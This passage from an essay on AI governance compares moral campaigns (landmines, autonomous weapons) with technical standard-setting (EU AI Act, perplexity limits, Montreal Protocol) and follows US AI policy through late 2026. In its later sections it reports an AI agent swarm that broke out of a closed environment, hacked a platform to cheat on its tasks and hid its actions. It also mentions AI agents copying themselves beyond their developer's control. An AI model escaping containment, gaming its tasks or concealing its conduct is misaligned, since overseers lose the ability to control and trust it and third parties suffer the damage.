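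By May 1997, about 60 states, nearly a third of the world's, supported the landmine ban. France and Britain, which both produced mines, joined them in the middle of the year. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela also influenced other governments, especially in Africa. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, and it took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined.

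The treaty has achieved a lot without them. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and cleared large areas of land. Even the United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991, though it agreed in November 2024 to supply some to Ukraine.

Since then, the absence of the largest military powers has mattered more. Russia laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Five of its neighbours, including Poland and Finland, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of defending themselves with mines. The norm had lasted more than 25 years in their region, but it weakened when they felt threatened by an army that did not share it.

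### Autonomous weapons

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, tried to establish a norm against them before armies used them widely. They launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the next year.

The members of the same convention set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had deployed them on a significant scale. The United States, Russia and China all accepted that ban. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas they increasingly want drones that can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links.

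ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), published in June, described that November's review conference as the chance to start negotiating a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a great power, proposed such negotiations. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to them. Its 128 member states instead told a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

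The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Because the convention works by consensus, either country alone could have blocked a stronger mandate. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

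Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. That is about half the members of the United Nations, well above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink would start to expect a norm cascade. But being open to negotiations is a much weaker commitment than adopting a norm, and the states that matter most for these weapons are not among those leading the effort.

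Campaigners could seek a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as they did for landmines. The CCW works by consensus, but the UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons. A treaty negotiated without the consensus rule could probably be stricter. But a country that gives up autonomous weapons remains exposed to those of its enemies, whereas one that gives up landmines can still make its own fields safe.

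The campaign has at least made governments argue about human control in moral terms. Three days after the conference, the president of the ICRC told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *No weapon, technology or method of war*). Russia's claim that existing law covers these weapons also implies that some uses would be wrong. Activists told ABC News that armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, and nobody can say how much more widely armies would have used these weapons without the campaign.

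### Moral arguments about AI

Campaigners against superintelligence make a similar claim about human control, but apply it to building a technology as well as using it. Their main moral argument is that a developer whose AI system could kill everyone is putting billions of people at risk without their consent. Stuart Russell has compared this to playing Russian roulette with all of humanity. The companies have made this argument easier to make by estimating the danger themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going very badly.

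The consent argument does not depend on such a high estimate. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than most estimates of the death toll of the Second World War. Still, governments routinely let companies impose small risks on people without asking each person's permission. Airlines fly over people's homes, for example, but governments certify aircraft and can ground them. Frontier AI companies mostly face no similar controls. The argument therefore supports licensing at least as well as a ban.

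Supporters of rapid development can also make a moral argument. If AI speeds up medical research, a pause could delay treatments, and people who never agreed to wait could die as a result. Campaigners for a pause can answer that extinction is worse than a delay in finding cures because it is permanent. That answer is strong if the risk of extinction is substantial, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the risk is tiny and expects to die during the pause.

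Arguments from human dignity apply most naturally to particular uses of AI. In 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Pope Leo XIV has continued to press for limits on AI weapons. The religious leaders who joined the Pro-Human Assembly raised similar concerns about work and family life. Someone persuaded by these arguments may want rules on weapons and AI companions without a view on how much computation a company may use to train a model.

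Resignations give moral claims some credibility because the people who resign give something up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later stopped making such an agreement a condition of keeping shares. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in 2026 gave the Assembly a speaker with recent inside experience.

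Resigning is also a response to the many outsiders who wonder why anyone would help to build a technology that they think might kill them. In a threshold model, each public departure increases the number of people whom colleagues can see acting on their concerns, but it also removes someone with a low threshold from the company. If worried researchers leave one at a time, those who remain may be less likely to refuse an order or report a danger, so a threat by many employees to leave together would probably have more effect.

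Protests also make supporters visible to one another. Demonstrators marched through San Francisco under the slogan "Stop the AI Race" on 11 July 2026. Two months later, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were urging caution about the speed of development (Huo 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). The march is unlikely to have caused this, since alarming incidents with AI agents came to light the same summer. But when the heads of companies feel they must justify the pace of their own work, that is a sign of an emerging norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's standard. The companies have kept releasing more capable models, so the norm has affected their statements more than their actions.

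### Why AI is a harder case

| | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Many, often photographed | Few documented so far | Some already, but most of the feared harm is in the future |
| Usefulness | Limited, with military substitutes | High for armies | High for armies, companies, scientists and ordinary users |
| Who is to blame | The army that laid the mine | Disputed between commanders, manufacturers and states | Disputed between developers, investors, governments and users |
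| A treaty without the strongest states | Still saves lives in member countries | Leaves members facing the weapons | Lets an outsider build what the members have banned |

Campaigners cannot point to victims of harms that have not happened yet, so they look for people harmed by current AI. Parents whose children died after using chatbots have moved legislators, but their testimony leads most directly to rules on chatbots. Campaigners still have to connect these deaths to the danger from much more capable models, and each added step in the argument gives listeners another place to disagree.

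People can learn to condemn risky behaviour itself. Most now think drunk driving is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. But that norm gained support because people had already died, including the 13-year-old whose mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980. A closer parallel is Leo Szilard's attempt in the late 1930s, before nuclear fission had caused any harm, to persuade other physicists to keep their fission research secret. A study covered in Hatz's review finds that these efforts had limited or ambiguous success, though they probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

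Biologists have done better at restraining the editing of human embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The norm against such experiments held even though most of the feared harm had not yet happened. But there was one obvious person to blame, and very little money depended on continuing the work. AI researchers, by contrast, usually gain pay and prestige by making models more capable.

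Temperance is an uncomfortable precedent for AI campaigners because AI is useful. American temperance campaigners won a constitutional ban on alcohol that began in 1920, a much greater victory than any AI campaign has had, but many people went on drinking and the country repealed the ban in 1933. Under a pause or a ban on superintelligence, people could keep the AI they already use, so either measure would be easier to sustain than one that took away a tool they rely on. This is a reason for campaigners to condemn the race to build superintelligence without condemning AI in general.

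It is hard to blame any one AI company because each can say that its rivals would continue if it stopped. This may be true, and if so, accusing one company achieves little and the campaign has to direct its demand at governments, which can stop all of them. Each government can then make the same excuse about other governments, so the campaign has to demand a treaty. But it is hard to direct outrage at the lack of a treaty, because no single politician can be blamed for it.

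### Objections and replies

Moral language can polarise. A politician who calls a practice evil will find it hard to accept a compromise that allows some of it, and opponents who feel accused may harden their position. American politics has been deadlocked over abortion in this way for decades. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, politicising AI made people less ready to mobilise, which adds to the concern. Harsh accusations may also alienate company employees whose help the campaign needs.

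Moral campaigns can accept some bargains. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Many abolitionists found this repugnant, but the payment bought off opposition that might have delayed the law. AI campaigners can likewise condemn a reckless race while offering companies a single national rule. An alliance that includes churches, unions and conservatives also makes it harder for either political party to claim the moral cause as its own.

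Others object that only conscientious developers will follow a norm without verification. They argue that careful companies would stop while careless ones continued, so the most dangerous work would move to the people least troubled by it. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty support this objection, as does Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

Supporters can reply that a norm sometimes has to come first. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that established norms against chemical and biological weapons helped states agree on sanctions and intrusive inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War. A norm can also help with verification. Training a frontier model takes many skilled people, and if most of them thought a secret project was wrong, it would be harder to staff and conceal. This would help less with a military programme in a country that punishes whistleblowers severely.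 Moral pressure could help persuade the United States and China to negotiate a treaty, but each government would still want to count the other's AI chips.

The evidence may be misleading because scholars prefer to study campaigns that succeeded. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 200 moral campaigns succeed, and that 18 of the 20 successes and 90 of the 180 failures have an easily pictured victim. Someone who studies only the successes will conclude that such a victim nearly guarantees success. But campaigns with one succeed only 18 times in 108, or about 17 percent of the time, compared with 2 times in 92, or about 2 percent, for campaigns without one. In this example, an easily pictured victim makes success much more likely, but most campaigns that have one still fail.

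Finnemore and Sikkink avoid the worst of this problem by discussing temperance and noting that many norms never reach a tipping point. Even so, most of their detailed evidence comes from the campaigns for women's suffrage and against landmines. A fairer test would follow a large set of campaigns from the start, including those that disappeared and left few records. The campaign against autonomous weapons is useful partly because scholars can study it before they know the outcome.

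## Technical standard-setting and how it differs from moral mobilisation

In technical standard-setting, experts agree on definitions, measurements, tests and procedures that rules can rely on. A moral campaign can persuade people that nobody should build superintelligence, but an inspector also needs standards to identify which training runs to stop. Few people outside the industry follow this work, yet it can determine whether a measure is possible and how strict it is.

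### From a draft to a legal duty

Usually, a company, a government or a national standards body first proposes a standard. A committee of specialists, mostly paid by their employers, writes a draft. Other experts comment, the committee revises the text, and the member bodies vote. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) looks for consensus, by which it means that nobody keeps up a serious objection, even if some members disagree.

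A technical standard is not binding on its own. It gains force when someone with power refers to it, such as a legislature writing it into a law or a customer writing it into a contract. For example, a hospital might buy AI software only from suppliers certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations manage their AI systems. A court deciding whether a company was careless can consider whether it followed the usual standard. Members of the World Trade Organization also have to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a committee's text can spread to countries that had little part in writing it.

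### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU AI Act depends on standards more than most laws do. It requires systems it calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leave only "acceptable" risks. A developer can't test a product against those words. Since 1985 the EU has dealt with this problem by putting broad requirements in its product laws and asking private standards bodies to fill in the details.

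In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act took effect, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies from across Europe comment and vote on them. The Commission then checks each text and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

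A developer that follows a listed standard gains a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must assume that it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Other developers may use their own methods but have to show that these are good enough, which costs more and leaves them less certain that they comply. Most companies will therefore want to follow the standard, even though it is formally voluntary. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them.

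The Commission wanted the full set of standards by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed the date, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only at the end of October. That month they shortened their procedure so that a well-supported draft could skip the final vote. Their joint committee, JTC 21, had a hard task because product engineers know how to write a test for a faulty brake but have little experience of writing one for unfair treatment, and because dozens of national delegations had to agree.

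The delay in the standards led to a change in the law. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and companies argued that they could not prepare for requirements nobody had spelled out. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until the standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to make those two dates fixed. Some of the companies that asked for more time also disliked the duties, but even the law's supporters found it hard to answer their argument about the missing standards.

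The Commission's request did not cover general-purpose models. The Act presumes that such a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Scholefield and colleagues note that this threshold is a tenth of California's. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for these models in under a year, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance until a standard exists. The drawback of this faster route is that companies can decline to sign. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

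### How standards can make a measure feasible

A legislature can forbid the release of dangerous models only if someone can determine which models are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test much like the novice trial Luca Righetti suggested, in which people simulate the central steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. If a law referred to such a test, developers could prepare for it and inspectors could repeat it.

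Agreement on one test also makes compliance cheaper. If ten governments each required their own evaluation at $2 million per model, a developer would pay $20 million for each model. A single, more thorough evaluation that all ten accepted might cost $4 million. The lower cost would give supporters of mandatory testing a better answer to the objection that such testing protects large companies from smaller competitors.

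Technical committees can also give rival governments a place to meet. ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. An American institute runs the committee's secretariat, its first meeting was in Beijing, and American and Chinese experts have worked on its vocabulary. Agreeing on what counts as a training run doesn't commit either government to limiting training runs, but it leaves them less to argue about if they ever negotiate a limit.

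Such cooperation gets harder as the information involved becomes more sensitive. Hatz reviews a study by Ding of cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. The more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Similarly, a shared test of unreleased AI models would require much more trust than a shared vocabulary does.

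### How standards can hold a measure back

Even a standard that arrives on time may not stay useful for long. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. California's law applies only to models above that figure. The law counts later rounds of training as well as the first, so Anthropic's numbers may not be exactly comparable. If they are, the law misses much of the frontier it was written to cover. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, want officials to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months, far faster than JTC 21 has worked.

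Companies have the most specialists and the strongest reasons to send them to standards committees. The work takes years of meetings, which unions and civil rights groups can rarely afford to attend. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests would work, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards, but they also know which tests their employers would fail and have a reason to oppose them.

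Companies also control much of the information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still could not use this evidence to build or challenge a standard.

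A committee can also make a political choice as if it were a technical one. Suppose the test with novices finds that 5 percent succeed without the model and 8 percent succeed with it. Engineers can make that measurement more precise, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether the public should accept the added danger in return for a tool that helps biologists. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes company safety frameworks in which developers themselves specify which capabilities would pose intolerable risk. The AI Act leaves a similar decision, about what "acceptable" means, partly to JTC 21. A legislature can set the tolerated level of risk itself and leave only the measurement to experts, but few legislators want to vote on how much risk of mass killing is acceptable.

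### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how to measure what a limit on AI would restrict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining alone. Testers take a text of *N* tokens that the model has not seen and record the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

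log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining *loss*.

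Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.7 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. A model at that level would typically give the right token a probability of about one half.

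OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity has two advantages as a measure: it applies in the same way whether people or AI systems do the research behind a model, and it remains informative after scores on ordinary benchmarks near their maximum. Understanding AI reports that on one such benchmark, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting scores. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent.

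On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI has an index that combines many benchmarks, and the figures Faisal reports compare the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of that index.

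| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's loss by more than a small margin, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and hardly affected OpenAI's other models until 2026.

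Another objection is that developers could cheat. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens.

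Less obvious versions are possible because a few confident errors can outweigh many good predictions. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the other time. Its perplexity is about 2.8. A second model gives the right token 0.7 eight times and 0.2 twice, so its perplexity is about 1.8. The second model looks better although its first choice is right less often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate. Auditors could look for tricks in the training data, or give the model a little extra training to see whether hidden abilities appear, but Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

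Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach a model to pursue the wrong thing. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and according to 凤凰网科技, the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections because it implies that the limit could do harm, not just that it might do too little.

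Comparing companies is also a problem because, as Davidmanheim pointed out, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other splits it into 180, its model's log-perplexity is 0.67, which crosses a limit of 0.68 even though the model predicts no better. Dividing the loss by the number of words instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would be easy. A harder problem is that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Anthropic also raised this problem, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Larsen and colleagues add that a company could then catch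 up very quickly once the limit rose.

Pachocki conceded several of these points in the original essay, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They treat its omission of reinforcement learning as a reason to add other limits later. But they also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for companies to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, in which case a cap on perplexity could come too late.

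Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed measuring AI's share of the research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they have weaknesses. A capability index relies on benchmarks, which become less useful over time. A developer could also cheat, as with perplexity, by delaying some of a model's training until after the test.

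An agreement would need more than a yardstick. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. A more accurate yardstick would not settle those questions, and a company could accept almost any yardstick if it expected the limit to be well above its next model.

### The two routes compared

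| | Moral mobilisation | Technical standard-setting |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | What people find acceptable, and what politicians lose by refusing | What a rule covers, how anyone checks it and what it costs to obey |
| Who takes part | Victims, churches, unions, employees, voters | Engineers, standards bodies, companies, regulators |
| What counts as success | Leaders feel they must justify the practice, then end it | Different testers get the same result, and laws or contracts rely on it |
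| Speed | Unpredictable, often slow for years and then sudden | Several years, on a timetable that often slips |
| Reversibility | Hard to repeal, but can weaken when people feel threatened | A committee can tighten or loosen it with little publicity |
| Typical failure | A popular demand that nobody can turn into a rule | A precise rule that is late, out of date or too weak to matter |

Revising technical standards quietly is useful when the technology changes every few months. But it also lets a company undo a campaign's victory by persuading a committee to raise a threshold long after the protests have ended. Campaigners who win a strict limit therefore need a representative present when experts review it.

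Either route can look more successful than it is. A campaign can have strong support in polls and still not produce a law, and a standard can be used around the world without restricting what companies do. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows that a company manages its AI in an orderly way, but it does not show that the company's models are safe.

Standard-setting and moral mobilisation can also interfere with each other. Someone who helps to set a threshold appears to approve of everything below it, which is awkward for a campaigner who thinks the whole enterprise is wrong. Company engineers may stop sharing data with people who call their work immoral. These are good reasons for different organisations to do the two jobs, but not for those organisations to ignore each other.

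### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. People could easily picture that harm, and many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays. The United States banned most sprays containing CFCs in 1978. Refrigerators and foam were harder to do without, and their makers went on using CFCs.

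Expert work alone did not produce a limit either. A committee under the UN Environment Programme assessed the science from 1977, but eight years later governments had agreed only to a convention that required no cuts. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public far more than the earlier forecasts had.

Substitutes made the next step affordable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when strict rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it announced that they could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it endorsed an international limit. It also had a commercial motive, since American producers already faced restrictions that their foreign competitors did not.

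In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Negotiators needed a common unit, so they weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so a country got the same credit for giving up 125 tonnes of CFC-113 as for giving up 100 tonnes of CFC-11. Negotiators defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which officials could work out from factory and customs records.

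The protocol also provided for panels of scientists, engineers and economists, some of them from industry, to report at least every four years. In 1989 the panels reported that deeper cuts were necessary and technically possible. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later they moved the date up to 1996. For chemicals already on the list, the parties can tighten the schedule by a vote that binds all of them, without sending a new treaty to every parliament. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040.

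This history fits the comparison fairly well. Public alarm made governments want a limit, technical work gave them one they could measure, and the panels made it stricter as knowledge improved. But the history doesn't show that the two routes are enough, because without substitutes the same alarm and panels might have produced much weaker cuts. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can offer narrower AI systems, such as models that design drugs, as a partial substitute, but a company that hopes to automate all research is unlikely to see them as equivalent.

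Cheating would also matter more for AI than for ozone, because if even one secret project produced superintelligence, it might be impossible to correct the damage. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer could withstand the damage.

### Whether a ban on superintelligence needs both

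Campaigners for a ban already have a popular demand, but neither the Statement on Superintelligence nor the Sanders and Casar bill gives regulators a definition they could easily apply before a training run starts. Engineers could offer a more practical definition by combining several measures. For instance, a cap on loss would cover a very strong pretrained model, while a capability score would cover a weaker one that later training had improved.

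Without outside pressure, though, the engineers would probably set those numbers at levels their employers would accept. Altman and Brockman want limits but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Pressure from people who think it is wrong to take the risk could make the first limit low enough to stop some AI development. On this view, a ban needs a technical definition to be enforceable, but without a moral demand behind it, that definition would permit whatever the companies were planning to build.

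Some people who want a ban would deny that it has to wait for a workable definition, and they have a strong case. Nobody has built superintelligence, so nobody can check a definition against an example. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If a committee insists on a proven measure, a company may train the system the committee was supposed to prevent before it finishes. The companies also hold most of the data and can always ask for another study. Davidmanheim concludes that developers should stop all training first and agree on the rules afterwards.

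Even a complete halt to AI training needs some definition, because "all training" would include a hospital's model for reading scans. But the definition can be crude. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations without claiming that superintelligence begins there, and governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. However, a crude limit has to be strict enough to allow for error, so it stops a good deal of harmless work and gives many more companies and researchers a reason to oppose it.

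## A test case: the United States from June to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the United States had a serious AI incident, public alarm, several fully drafted bills and an election. Advocates who prepare for policy windows had been waiting for roughly this combination. Some of them had written down their expectations beforehand, which makes these months a fairer test than cases whose outcome everyone already knew. By early December the administration had restricted some models and made agreements with companies and with China, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

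### From the June order to the September alarm

The Trump administration began intervening months before the alarm peaked. In June an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice.

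Outsiders could not see the framework's terms. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the text to write safeguards into law. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

In July, OpenAI lost control of a swarm of its own AI agents, the incident that most alarmed people in the industry. The agents broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models, to cheat on their tasks, and they hid what they were doing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists this hack among the causes of a shift in public opinion. It also mentions an Anthropic report on users who had sought help with research that could aid bioweapons, and the growing number of people who had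 seen for themselves what AI could do.

Jacob Coxon set off public alarm in the second week of September, about two months after the hack, when he resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps, which Cheng (2026) summarises in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to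 bring in authoritarian ones.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay the same day. Google's leadership agreed within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would open up to evaluators too. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law requiring tests of frontier models and letting the government block unsafe ones.

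The company leaders wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to fatalism in the industry. If somebody will eventually build whatever can be built, the reasoning goes, an indefinite pause cannot work, but slowing progress might give people time to prepare. Amodei later said he would accept a verified pause if it were truly global and included China, though he thought that unlikely.

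### The bills on offer

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by 14 September. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the most demanding bill early that month and published it on the 23rd.

Besides its permanent ban on superintelligence and its pause on advanced AI, the Sanders and Casar bill would create a licensing regime under a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have a board of scientific advisers. Roll Call reports that developers would have to send the department their plans before starting work and get its approval before any public release.

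The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Inspectors could test for some of these traits today, which they cannot do for superintelligence. But the list may cover more than the bill's sponsors intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hid their behaviour, and a strict regulator might count that as deception and conclude that the bill bans models already on sale.

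The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX), deals with models that have already gone wrong. It would require powerful frontier models to have a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy (R-LA) would leave control of the mechanism with the company. If the government thought a model was unsafe in an emergency and the company disagreed, the model could be shut down under the first bill but keep running under the second. Neither bill's mechanism would help much once an agent had copied itself to computers that its developer did not control.

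Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders to hold a vote on their 2025 testing bill, Solender (2026) reported on 15 September in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Majority Leader John Thune was meanwhile working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, joined them. Their unpublished text built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress.

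### Why the Senate talks stalled

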